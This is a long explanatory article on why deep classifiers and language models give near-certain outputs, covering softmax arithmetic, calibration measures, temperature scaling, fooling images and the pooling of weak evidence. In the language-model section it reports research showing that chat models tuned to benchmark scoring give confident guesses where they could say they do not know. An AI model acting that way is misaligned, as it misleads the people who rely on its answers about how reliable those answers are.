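# Why deep networks give near-certain outputs from noisy inputs, and whether their layers form abstractions

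## What is being claimed about certainty and abstraction?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many simpler functions, called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Engineers use these networks to recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and predict the next word of a text. In many of these uses, the last step assigns a probability to every answer on a fixed list, and often one answer gets nearly all the probability. For example, an image classifier may return "Samoyed" (a white, wolf-like breed of dog) at 99.7% for a grainy, badly lit photograph with a fence across half the dog, even though no single pixel is strong evidence of a Samoyed.

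One explanation, the *constraint account*, is that outputs are near-certain because constraints and stacked functions rule out possible answers one after another until a single one remains. No stage has to represent anything as general as "dog". Another, the *abstraction account*, is that deeper layers represent general properties that hold across many inputs, and the network computes its answer from those. Both could be true, since a network could use abstractions to narrow down the answers, and this is part of the reason the dispute is hard to settle.

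### One photograph, from pixels to a probability

If the photograph is 224 pixels on a side, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, the network's input is a list x of 150,528 numbers. Sensor noise changes most of them a little, and a change of light can change all of them a lot. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field in *Nature*, used the Samoyed to show how poorly these numbers match what a person would say is in the picture. Two Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings can be very different pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same position, on similar backgrounds, can be very similar.

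The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a non-linear function, commonly max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without the non-linear step, stacking layers would add no expressive power, because a chain of linear functions is also a linear function. The result is a new list of numbers, h₁ = f₁(x). The second layer computes h₂ = f₂(h₁), and so on. Each list is that layer's *representation* of the photograph. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled examples to reduce the error of the final output.

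The last layer returns one number per class, the class's *logit*, an unnormalised score that can be any real number. Say the network has only three classes, and the logits are 12 for Samoyed, 6 for white wolf and 5 for Arctic fox. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(12) is about 162,755, exp(6) about 403 and exp(5) about 148, so Samoyed gets 99.66%, white wolf 0.25% and Arctic fox 0.09%.

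The formula partly explains why outputs are near-certain. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, and each extra point of gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leader 88% and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, so a moderate lead is enough for near-certainty. Doubling all three logits doubles the gaps, which raises Samoyed from 99.66% to above 99.999% without changing the order of the classes.

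The *confidence* of an output is the probability of its top answer. If a dog-or-wolf classifier returns 99% and 1%, its confidence is 99%; if it returns 50% and 50%, its confidence is 50%, which is as low as two classes allow. *Entropy* measures how widely the whole distribution spreads, in bits:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The 50/50 output has an entropy of 1 bit, the 99/1 output has about 0.08 bits, and a 100/0 output has 0 bits.

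With two classes, confidence and entropy determine each other, but with a thousand, classifiers with the same confidence can have very different entropies. A classifier that gives 60% to Samoyed and 40% to white wolf has an entropy of 0.97 bits. One that gives 60% to Samoyed and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining 999 classes has an entropy of about 5 bits. Any explanation by elimination has to distinguish these cases, because the first classifier has eliminated every alternative to Samoyed except white wolf, while the second has eliminated none.

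### What "certain" can mean

Calling a network certain may mean that its output is peaked (confidence near one, entropy near zero), that the output is correct, or that it stays the same when the input is disturbed. One run of the network shows whether the output is peaked. Checking whether it is correct also requires a label from outside the network. Testing stability takes many runs. The answer for a photograph x is stable, up to disturbances of size ε, if x + δ gets the same top class as x for every δ no larger than ε.

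Each of these can occur without the others. Multiplying all the logits by a hundred would make almost every output peaked without correcting any mistakes. Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe the conventional wisdom that networks are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data, but dispute it for high-dimensional inputs. Correct answers can also be unstable. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that some patterns help to predict the class but do not survive small changes to the pixels. A classifier that relies on such patterns can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a near copy. A function that labels every input "Samoyed" is perfectly stable but wrong whenever the input is anything else.

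The usual way of putting the puzzle, certainty out of noise, runs these together. A peaked output is cheap, as the scaling of logits shows. What needs explaining is an output that is peaked and also usually right when the individual inputs are this poor. (Researchers call the agreement between confidence and accuracy *calibration*, and whether a given network has it is a matter for measurement.)

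### The constraint account

The argument here is a composite. Its premises have separate sources, and none of the authors credited with a premise below defends the whole.

1. *Individual inputs are unreliable.* A pixel's value depends on pose, light and background as well as on the class. The comparison of Samoyeds and wolves by LeCun and colleagues makes this point.
2. *Intermediate functions combine them.* LeCun and colleagues describe a deep network as a stack of simple modules, each of which makes the representation more selective (sensitive to the differences that separate classes) and more invariant (insensitive to the rest).
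3. *Constraints exclude most combinations.* Almost no arrangement of 150,528 numbers is a photograph of anything. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, include this among their general assumptions about the world: probability concentrates near regions with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and different classes occupy separate regions with little in between.
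4. *Repeated narrowing leaves one class.* Each layer removes some of the remaining alternatives, until only one has an appreciable probability. The nearest support comes from Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam’s razor*, who studies a much simpler kind of machine.

If all four hold, near-certainty follows without any layer representing a general concept. Elimination is also fast, since ten yes-or-no tests that each rule out half of the remaining candidates reduce a thousand classes to about one. A real network rules candidates out gradually, as their logits fall further below the highest one, but the arithmetic is loosely similar.

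Constraints can also act between findings. In *explaining away*, evidence for one cause of an observation weakens the case for another. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a traveller who worries on hearing that the burglar alarm at home has gone off, then relaxes when the radio reports a minor earthquake in the area. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but once the alarm has gone off, evidence for one makes the other less likely. In the photograph, evidence of overexposure could similarly weaken the case for white fur. But explaining away is a property of probabilistic models with explicit hidden causes, and an ordinary classifier doesn't necessarily compute anything equivalent.

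The narrowing premise is the weakest part of the argument. In Fink's machine, every node applies a randomly chosen Boolean function to all the nodes below it. A Boolean function is a rule that turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. Fink illustrates this with a group of friends in which your mood depends on the moods of Alice and Bob, and each of theirs depends on Carol's and Dan's. The chance that you are happy whatever Carol and Dan feel is 17%, and it grows with each further layer of friends. This is higher than the one in sixteen, about 6%, that one might expect because sixteen rules are possible for each person.

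So stacking can lose distinctions without anyone designing it to. In the limit, though, it produces a machine that ignores its input and outputs "Samoyed" for everything. A useful classifier has to lose the distinctions within each class and keep the ones between classes. Fink's probabilities also range over possible machines, whereas a softmax output gives probabilities over classes for one photograph. His result makes it plausible that depth tends to narrow the range of outputs, but it doesn't explain how a trained network narrows towards the right answer.

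*DNNs as layers of cooperating classifiers* describes each hidden unit (an individual number in a representation) by the classes whose examples activate it, which suits the constraint account well. For example, a unit that is active for Samoyeds, polar bears and Arctic foxes and zero for everything else filters the list of candidates. We can describe its part in the elimination without asking whether it stands for "white animal", but a defender of the other account would want to ask that.

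### The abstraction account

Bengio and colleagues wrote that deep architectures "can potentially lead to progressively more *abstract* features" at higher layers, meaning those further removed from the data. They reason that abstract concepts can often be built from less abstract ones, and that a stack of layers is a natural way to build them. They characterise abstract concepts largely by their invariance to most local changes in the input. A category that covers very varied inputs is therefore a highly non-linear function of the pixels, which a single weighted sum cannot compute.

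LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described the steps for images. The first layer typically detects edges at particular places and angles. The second detects motifs, which are arrangements of edges, even when the edges shift slightly. A third may assemble motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of parts. *Deep Learning for AI*, their later Turing lecture, presents the idea as a belief about why deep networks excel, which is that features in one layer combine in many ways to make more abstract features in the next. In 2020, the opening article of a series on the insides of vision networks in the online journal Distill called this the "original narrative of deep learning" and noted some recent scepticism about it.

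Long before neural networks, John Locke asked how anyone could form the general idea of a triangle when particular triangles have incompatible angles and sides. Buckner's answer, in *Empiricism without Magic*, is *transformational abstraction*. The successive layers of a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over the image) convert its representations of a category's members into formats more tolerant of "nuisance variation" such as size, position and rotation. In an image he takes from neuroscientists, the categories are tangled at the pixel level like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and the layers unfold the sheets until a flat cut can separate them. The general idea of a triangle is then a region in the space of representations, so forming it doesn't require imagining a single triangle with incompatible properties. Buckner sets aside concepts in the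 stricter sense that requires shared, objective standards of correctness.

The account requires a deep layer to encode a property in a form that carries over from one context to another, and the network to use that encoding to compute its output. Bengio and colleagues provide a basis for both requirements. They assume that separate factors generate the data, and that what is learned about one factor mostly holds whatever values the others take. They also assume that in a good high-level representation the factors are related in simple, typically linear ways, which makes it reasonable to put a linear predictor on top.

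Invariance alone does not meet these commitments. Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariant features, which discard information such as pose and lighting, from *disentangled* ones, which keep that information but let each factor vary on its own. The constraint account describes the discarding of information. A network that kept "facing left" as a separate property, in the same form for dogs and buses, would be doing something that ruling out class labels does not require.

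### Where the predictions part

For ordinary photographs of familiar classes, the two accounts predict much the same things: outputs should be peaked, deeper representations should change less with pose and light, and photographs of one class should lie closer together in those representations. *Outside the Box* (2019), which proposes a way of monitoring networks, works from the assumption that layers close to the output contain high-level information, and that representations there are similar within a class and different between classes. Either account would predict this similarity, so finding it does not justify the phrase "high-level information", which is the only part of the assumption that favors one account over the other.

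Two networks could both assign 99.7% probability to the correct label for the Samoyeds in a test set, but compute it differently. A patchwork network has separate bundles of rules for white dogs on snow, on grass and on sofas. A general network computes the shape of the ears and muzzle independently of the background. Elimination describes both networks. To tell them apart, an experimenter could train a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off a layer's representation) to detect pointed ears in indoor photographs, then test it on outdoor ones. The probe should keep working on the general network and may well fail on the patchwork one. The experimenter could also alter the part of the representation that encodes ears. In the general network, this should shift the output in the same direction against every background.

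Success in such tests would count against the constraint account's claim that abstract concepts are not needed, but not against its claim that elimination takes place, which is compatible with the general network. The abstraction account can be too easy to satisfy, because "abstraction" can be defined so loosely that even the patchwork qualifies. The forum post *public static what is abstraction* defines an abstraction as a high-level map that still allows reliable predictions about the low-level territory for some set of queries, and a class label alone can meet that definition. Other definitions are stricter, including the exact numerical measure in *How are linear representations learned* (2026), so how much a network must do to count as having abstractions depends on the definition.

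## How certain are the final outputs, and how often are they right?

The 99.7% Samoyed is typical of some classifiers but not of others. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports average confidence and accuracy on test images for networks trained on four collections of small images. Confidence was 99.1% on handwritten digits, where accuracy was 99.5%, and 98.0% on house numbers cropped from street photographs, where accuracy was 96.5%. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, confidence was 94.9% and accuracy 91.1%. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in a hundred classes, confidence was 75.1% and accuracy 68.0%. So the premise that deep networks give near-certain outputs holds for the easy tasks but not, on average, for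 the hardest. Confidence also fell more slowly than accuracy, from slightly below it on digits to seven points above it on CIFAR-100.

### Measuring calibration

A single answer is either right or wrong, so checking a probability takes many answers. The usual measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

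ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. An invented classifier, tested on 1,000 photographs, might give this:

| Confidence bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 100 | 50% | 48 | 48% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 122 | 61% | 9 | 1.8 |
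| 80–95% | 200 | 90% | 156 | 78% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Above 95% | 500 | 99% | 465 | 93% | 6 | 3.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 7.4%. In the last row, 7% of the near-certain answers are wrong, although the confidence implies only 1%.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. A function that assigned a probability of 0.1% to each of a thousand equally common classes, whatever the photograph, would have an ECE of zero and be right once in a thousand tries. ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, which varies between papers, so small differences between papers' figures mean little.

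### From overconfident to underconfident image classifiers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of their time were overconfident, unlike older ones. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer LeNet, a 1990s design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet classified more images correctly, but its ECE was 16.5%. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a 152-layer ResNet had an ECE of 5.5%. Calibration got worse as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. They linked this to the training loss, which more confidence can still reduce after the network gets nearly every training image right.

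Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by a single number T before the softmax. After training, they chose the T that made the correct labels of held-out images most probable. In the Samoyed example, T = 2 reduces the logits from 12, 6 and 5 to 6, 3 and 2.5, which lowers Samoyed's probability from 99.66% to 92.6%. Temperature scaling left accuracy unchanged and cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet and from 5.5% to 1.9% for the ImageNet one. A more flexible correction, which recombined all the logits through a fitted matrix, overfitted the held-out images and raised the CIFAR-100 ResNet's ECE to 25.5%.

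Temperature scaling's success with a single number, T, suggests that much of the excess certainty in these networks came from the overall scale of the logits. The method can still leave networks overconfident. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) attributes this partly to the loss used to fit T. When the top answer is wrong, that loss rewards raising the true class's probability, which lowers confidence in the wrong answer only indirectly. The paper proposes fitting T so that confidence predicts whether the top answer is correct, which penalises confident mistakes directly.

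Later classifiers broke the trend towards overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. Several of the newer, more accurate families were also well calibrated, including the Vision Transformer, which adapts an architecture designed for language, and the MLP-Mixer, which uses no convolutions. Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error. More training data did not consistently improve or worsen calibration. After temperature scaling, one ResNet-based model had an ECE of 1.85% whether it was first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. This left architecture as the most likely explanation, though the paper offered it as speculation.

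*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were *under*confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1% respectively; for ConvNeXt, this meant widening the gaps between logits. On four collections of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, which is evidence against a general calibration advantage for designs without convolutions.

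Hekler and colleagues also found that blur, noise and similar image corruptions raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new models. In the underconfident models, this offset part of the original error, so ECE fell as the images got worse, mostly by luck rather than through robustness. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that had provided this offset. At the two most severe levels of corruption, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points, so a T that works on clean photographs can worsen calibration on corrupted ones.

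### When people disagree about the image

These tests treat one label as correct for each image, even if the image is too blurred for anyone to be sure. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recorded this uncertainty in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They showed the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 to 2,571 people online and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, an image that 30 people called a cat and 21 a dog would be labelled 59% cat and 41% dog instead of just "cat".

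Standard classifiers did not reproduce these distributions, even on some images where their top answer matched people's. Peterson and colleagues then trained eight kinds of network on the human distributions and, for comparison, on single labels for the same images. Training on the human distributions made the networks far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a less similar set, which included zebras under the label "horse". So some of the misplaced certainty comes from training on labels that treat one answer as certain, rather than from how the layers process the image.

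Human disagreement is a rough standard, though. Participants had to answer as quickly and accurately as they could about images 32 pixels wide, and people make far fewer errors on sharp photographs. Also, 51 judgements are too few to confirm a figure like 99.7%. Even if all 51 people agree, the true rate of disagreement could still be nearly 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

### Why a good language model is often uncertain

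A language model's final layer gives a probability to every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. One token should get nearly all the probability after "The capital of France is", but not after "She opened the door and", which has dozens of reasonable continuations.

The usual training loss penalises a language model for narrowing the options down to one when a sentence could continue in several ways. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that two continuations are equally common. A model that gives each 50% has an average loss of 0.69, while a model that gives them 99% and 1% has an average loss of 2.31, because half the time the next token is the one it gave 1%. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

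Being certain of each token is also different from being certain of the answer. A sentence of twenty tokens at 95% each has a probability of only 36%, but many other sentences would state the same fact. Token probabilities can also be high in false answers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, always taking its most probable token. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined to answer 147. The average probability per token was about 90% in correct answers and 86% in wrong ones, and the two groups overlapped too much to tell them apart by this measure. The five most confident wrong answers averaged about 95%.

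The model also did not reliably refuse to answer when it didn't know the answer. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. On 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it was wrong about two-thirds of the time and never refused.

Models' ratings of their own confidence are better predictors of correctness for some models than for others. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six chat models answer trivia questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Llama 2 13B's ratings predicted which answers were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a constant guess. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 72.7% and 56.7%, so the paper's conclusion that the ratings barely beat a constant guess is too harsh for that model. A classifier trained on data from Llama 2 13B's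 intermediate layers reached 77.9%, so the model's activations carried information about correctness that its ratings left out.

All of these are chat models. After the initial next-token training, developers adjust them using example conversations, human ratings or other rewards. These later stages are called *post-training*, and their objectives need not reward accurate probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) reproduces OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, a model from 2023. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, and less closely afterwards. Neither Kazei nor Liu and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison, so we cannot tell from their figures how much misplaced confidence post-training adds.

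Kalai and colleagues attribute confident guessing to the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model to do well on such tests favours guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. This explains well why models answer when they should decline, but it less clearly explains the high token probabilities inside the answer, which may mostly reflect how predictable the wording is.

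### Certainty about nonsense

An ordinary image classifier cannot decline to answer, because its softmax divides 100% among the listed classes even if the image shows none of them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that networks would label with high confidence. One of their methods was an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random, keeps the variants that raise the probability of a class, and repeats. Another was gradient ascent, which calculates the pixel changes that would raise that probability fastest. They found images that people could not recognise as anything, including some that looked like television static, to which networks gave familiar labels such as "lion" with 99.99% confidence.

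Classifiers give lower confidence to random noise than to noise optimised to raise it. Hein and colleagues tried smoothed random noise and found an average confidence of 82.5% for their CIFAR-10 classifier and 46.3% for their digit classifier, both below the figures for real images. When they adjusted the noise to maximise confidence, all four of their classifiers averaged 100% to three decimal places.

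The constraint account easily explains such images, because ruling out every other class requires no evidence that the remaining one is present. But the images do not refute the abstraction account, since an optimised image might strongly activate whatever general features a network has for lions without looking like a lion to a person.

Hein and colleagues also proved that high confidence far from the training data is almost unavoidable in ReLU networks, whose non-linear step is max(z, 0) or a close variant. The reasoning goes like this:

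1. Each hidden unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, returning zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant, so the logit of class k is vₖ·x + aₖ. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own v's and a's.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one for good.
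3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay the same size.
4. As the gaps grow, the softmax approaches 1 for the leading class.

The proof requires one class's logit to grow faster than all the others, which happens in almost every direction as long as no two classes have the same v in that region. Temperature scaling does not prevent near-certain outputs, because dividing the logits by a fixed T only slows the growth of the gaps between them.

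Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a photograph without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. The same trick still works on them. They multiplied random noise by increasing amounts until each classifier reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then cut every value back to the legal range, and over 98% of the images still got more than 95% confidence from each classifier. (At a factor of 8.1, about seven-eighths of the values hit the maximum, so the typical CIFAR-10 image here is a mostly white square with coloured specks.)

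Training can suppress much of this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to spread its probability evenly across the classes when given noise or the highest-confidence inputs they could find near that noise. Its average confidence on optimised noise fell from 100% to 11.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Scaling up the input far enough could still push its confidence to 99.9%. Removing the effect requires changing the network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class that provably prevents arbitrarily high confidence and, in ReLU networks, dominates the original classes far from the data.

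### When unfamiliar inputs make the output cautious

Kang and colleagues found the opposite tendency on unfamiliar inputs that a classifier is more likely to receive in use. They rotated digits, added noise to photographs, and gave sketches and artistic renditions to networks trained on photographs. Across eight datasets of images and text, outputs moved closer to a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was roughly the best prediction possible without the input. For a classifier, that is the frequency of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%, the least confident output possible.

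Kang and colleagues argue that the weights of a trained layer respond mainly to the limited set of directions that representations of training images tend to occupy. The representation of an unfamiliar image lies partly outside these directions, so the layer passes on a weaker signal, and later layers weaken it further. This leaves the effect of the bias terms, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. The researchers calculated that if the signal at a late layer were zero, the network's output would be close to the class frequencies. They also proved that the final signal can easily collapse in this way in simplified networks, assuming inputs of limited size.

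That assumption reconciles the two findings. The theorem of Hein and colleagues keeps the direction of the input fixed and increases its size without limit, so the biases eventually stop mattering. Kang and colleagues mostly change what the input looks like and keep its size ordinary, so the biases can dominate the output. One exception they list is adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered on purpose to mislead the network, presumably because the search for such inputs finds directions to which the weights respond.

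The drift is also only partial. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80.0% confidence on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no class. A complete reversion would have given about 10%. Lower confidence also doesn't make an ordinary classifier cautious, because it still returns its top class. Kang and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict rewards, which were 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the constant is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so these networks abstained more often as the noise increased, while the ordinary classifiers never abstained.

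These results count against the idea that stacked functions produce certainty just by narrowing. Fink's random machines lose sensitivity to the input as layers are added, and the trained networks of Kang and colleagues do something similar when the input is unfamiliar. But the trained networks then output a spread-out distribution over the classes. At ordinary input sizes, they give a peaked output only when the image contains patterns that the trained weights respond to.

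## How can many noisy inputs settle one class?

Part of the answer lies in the data rather than the network. If a photograph contains enough weak evidence, near-certainty can be correct, even from a single-layer classifier.

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose that a photograph shows either a Samoyed (S) or a wolf (W), that both are equally common, and that every pixel is either light or dark. If the pixels are independent of each other once the class is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives the odds as a product with one factor per pixel:

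P(S | x) / P(W | x) = P(S) / P(W) × Πₖ P(xₖ | S) / P(xₖ | W)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds = ln[P(S) / P(W)] + Σₖ ln[P(xₖ | S) / P(xₖ | W)]

With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits, so one layer of weighted sums followed by a softmax can do the whole calculation. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) explains that naive Bayes, a classifier that treats all features as independent within each class, produces probabilities of the same form as logistic regression. Logistic regression is a network with no hidden layers.

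If each pixel matches its class 55% of the time, it is light in 55% of Samoyed photographs and dark in 55% of wolf photographs. A matching pixel adds ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, to the log-odds of the true class, and a mismatched pixel subtracts the same amount. The average gain is 0.55 × 0.2 − 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.02 per pixel. This is tiny, but the expected total grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

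| Pixels | Expected log-odds of the true class | Standard deviation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 99.93% |

With 1,000 pixels, the log-odds fall below zero only when they are more than three standard deviations below their average, so fewer than one in a thousand classifications are wrong.

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong 0.07% of the time and log-odds of 20 correspond to a 2-in-a-billion chance of error. Its errors come almost entirely from unusual photographs in which the pixels are nearly balanced. If 510 pixels point to Samoyed and 490 to wolf, the log-odds are only 4, so the classifier gives Samoyed 98.2%, and 98.2% of such photographs do show a Samoyed. The classifier's outputs are peaked and usually right, although it has no intermediate functions and no concept of a dog.

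### When the evidence repeats itself

That calculation assumes the pixels are independent. Suppose instead that the 1,000 pixels form 20 groups of 50 identical pixels. Each pixel still matches its class 55% of the time, but the photograph now contains only 20 independent observations, and the best possible accuracy drops to about 67%.

A naive Bayes classifier that still assumes 1,000 independent pixels counts every observation 50 times. If 11 groups point to Samoyed and 9 to wolf, the correct probability of Samoyed is 60%. The classifier counts 100 more pixels for Samoyed than for wolf, computes log-odds of 20, and gives Samoyed a probability of more than 99.9999%. When the groups tie, which happens in 16% of photographs, it gives each class 50%. In the rest it is near-certain, and about 30% of those answers are wrong.

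*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators of consciousness, warns of the same double-counting. It cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Text classifiers have this problem too. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* gives evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach zero or one exponentially as a document gets longer, because the classifier treats every additional word as new information even though many are not.

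In the pixel example, temperature scaling with T = 50 would correct the probabilities exactly because every group has the same number of copies. Unequal copying is worse because it can also change the predicted class. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) considers a class that applies whenever at least two of three features are present, then adds a fourth feature that duplicates one of the three. If each feature counts equally and only the duplicated feature and its copy are absent, a two-to-one majority for the right class becomes a two-to-two tie.

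A trained network can avoid this mistake. Logistic regression has the same form as naive Bayes, but training fits its weights directly to the labels, without assuming anything about how the inputs depend on each other. It can therefore give each of the 50 copies a fiftieth of the weight. If 30% of its near-certain answers were wrong, its training loss would also be high, and training would reduce it. Correlated evidence thus fully explains overconfidence in naive Bayes but is only a possible explanation in deep networks. It is most plausible when inputs depend on each other in ways absent from the training data, as when blur damages neighbouring pixels together.

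### Pooling in an image classifier

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that pools evidence in almost this way. Their BagNet computes a logit for every class from each small square patch of a photograph separately, averages these logits over all the patches and applies a softmax. The positions of the patches don't affect the result. With 33-pixel-wide patches of 224-pixel-wide photographs, the correct class was among its five most probable answers 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel-wide patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

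Because the network adds up the evidence from each patch, Brendel and Bethge could trace each answer to particular patches. Much of the evidence for the tench, a large fish, came from human fingers against a greenish background, since people in the ImageNet photographs hold the fish up. Adding up evidence also means that a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Neighbouring patches overlap, so their evidence is far from independent, although training can scale the logits to allow for this.

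Some ordinary networks work more like this than others. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to keep the textures but destroy the overall shapes. The accuracy of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked patches one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, the separate effects roughly added up to the joint effect when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, as expected from pooling. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image, so addition describes them less well.

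BagNet computes the evidence from each patch with a deep network, so it does not prove that raw pixels are enough. But a classifier can need very little input. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 networks made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, even though people could see nothing meaningful in the rest. The remaining 5% is about 51 pixels. If these were independent and each 55% reliable, they would give an accuracy of only about 76%, so the selected pixels must have been much more informative than those in the worked example. The paper argues that their patterns are genuine statistical regularities of the benchmark, which a classifier can use to score well on the test set but which may be useless elsewhere.

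### How constraints rule out combinations

Evidence can also produce certainty by excluding combinations. Suppose there are separate detectors for an animal's ears, muzzle and tail, and each gives 70% to breed A and 10% to each of breeds B, C and D. If the three parts could come from different breeds, there would be 64 combinations, and the probability that all three came from A would be only 0.7³, or 34.3%.

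Real animals are not assembled that way, so suppose that only AAA, BBB, CCC and DDD can occur. The constraint removes 60 of the 64 combinations. AAA keeps its weight of 0.343, each of the other three has 0.1³ = 0.001, and dividing by the new total gives

P(A) = 0.343 / 0.346 ≈ 99.1%

Three detectors, each far from certain, have together settled the breed. The constraint also corrects errors. If the tail detector gives 70% to B instead of A, the surviving weights are 0.049 for AAA, 0.007 for BBB and 0.001 for each of the others, so A still gets 84%.

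This is the same arithmetic as adding log-odds. Each detector gives odds of 7 to 1 for A over B, so the three together give 343 to 1. Because the constraint requires all three parts to belong to one breed, a muzzle is evidence about ears. The constraint doesn't favour any breed by itself. If each detector gave 25% to every breed, the four permitted combinations would be equally probable. If each gave 40% to A and 20% to each of the others, the constraint would raise A to 73%.

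Constraints only amplify a lead already present in the evidence, and their effect depends on the detectors making independent errors. If all three detectors rely on the same smudge, the correct probability may be nearer 70% than 99%.

### Constraints at every level

If images are built from edges, parts and objects, as LeCun and colleagues described, constraints can apply at every level. To study this, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the *random hierarchy model*, an artificial source of data that generates inputs from the class downwards:

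1. Pick a class. A fixed list gives m different strings of s high-level features that can represent it. Choose one at random.
2. Replace each of those features with one of its own m strings of s lower-level features.
3. Repeat for L levels in total. The result is an input with sᴸ symbols.

The strings on each list are assigned at random when the task is set up, and no string can represent two different features. Cagnetta and colleagues call the m strings for one feature *synonyms*. Without noise, anyone who knows the lists can work back up to the class unambiguously.

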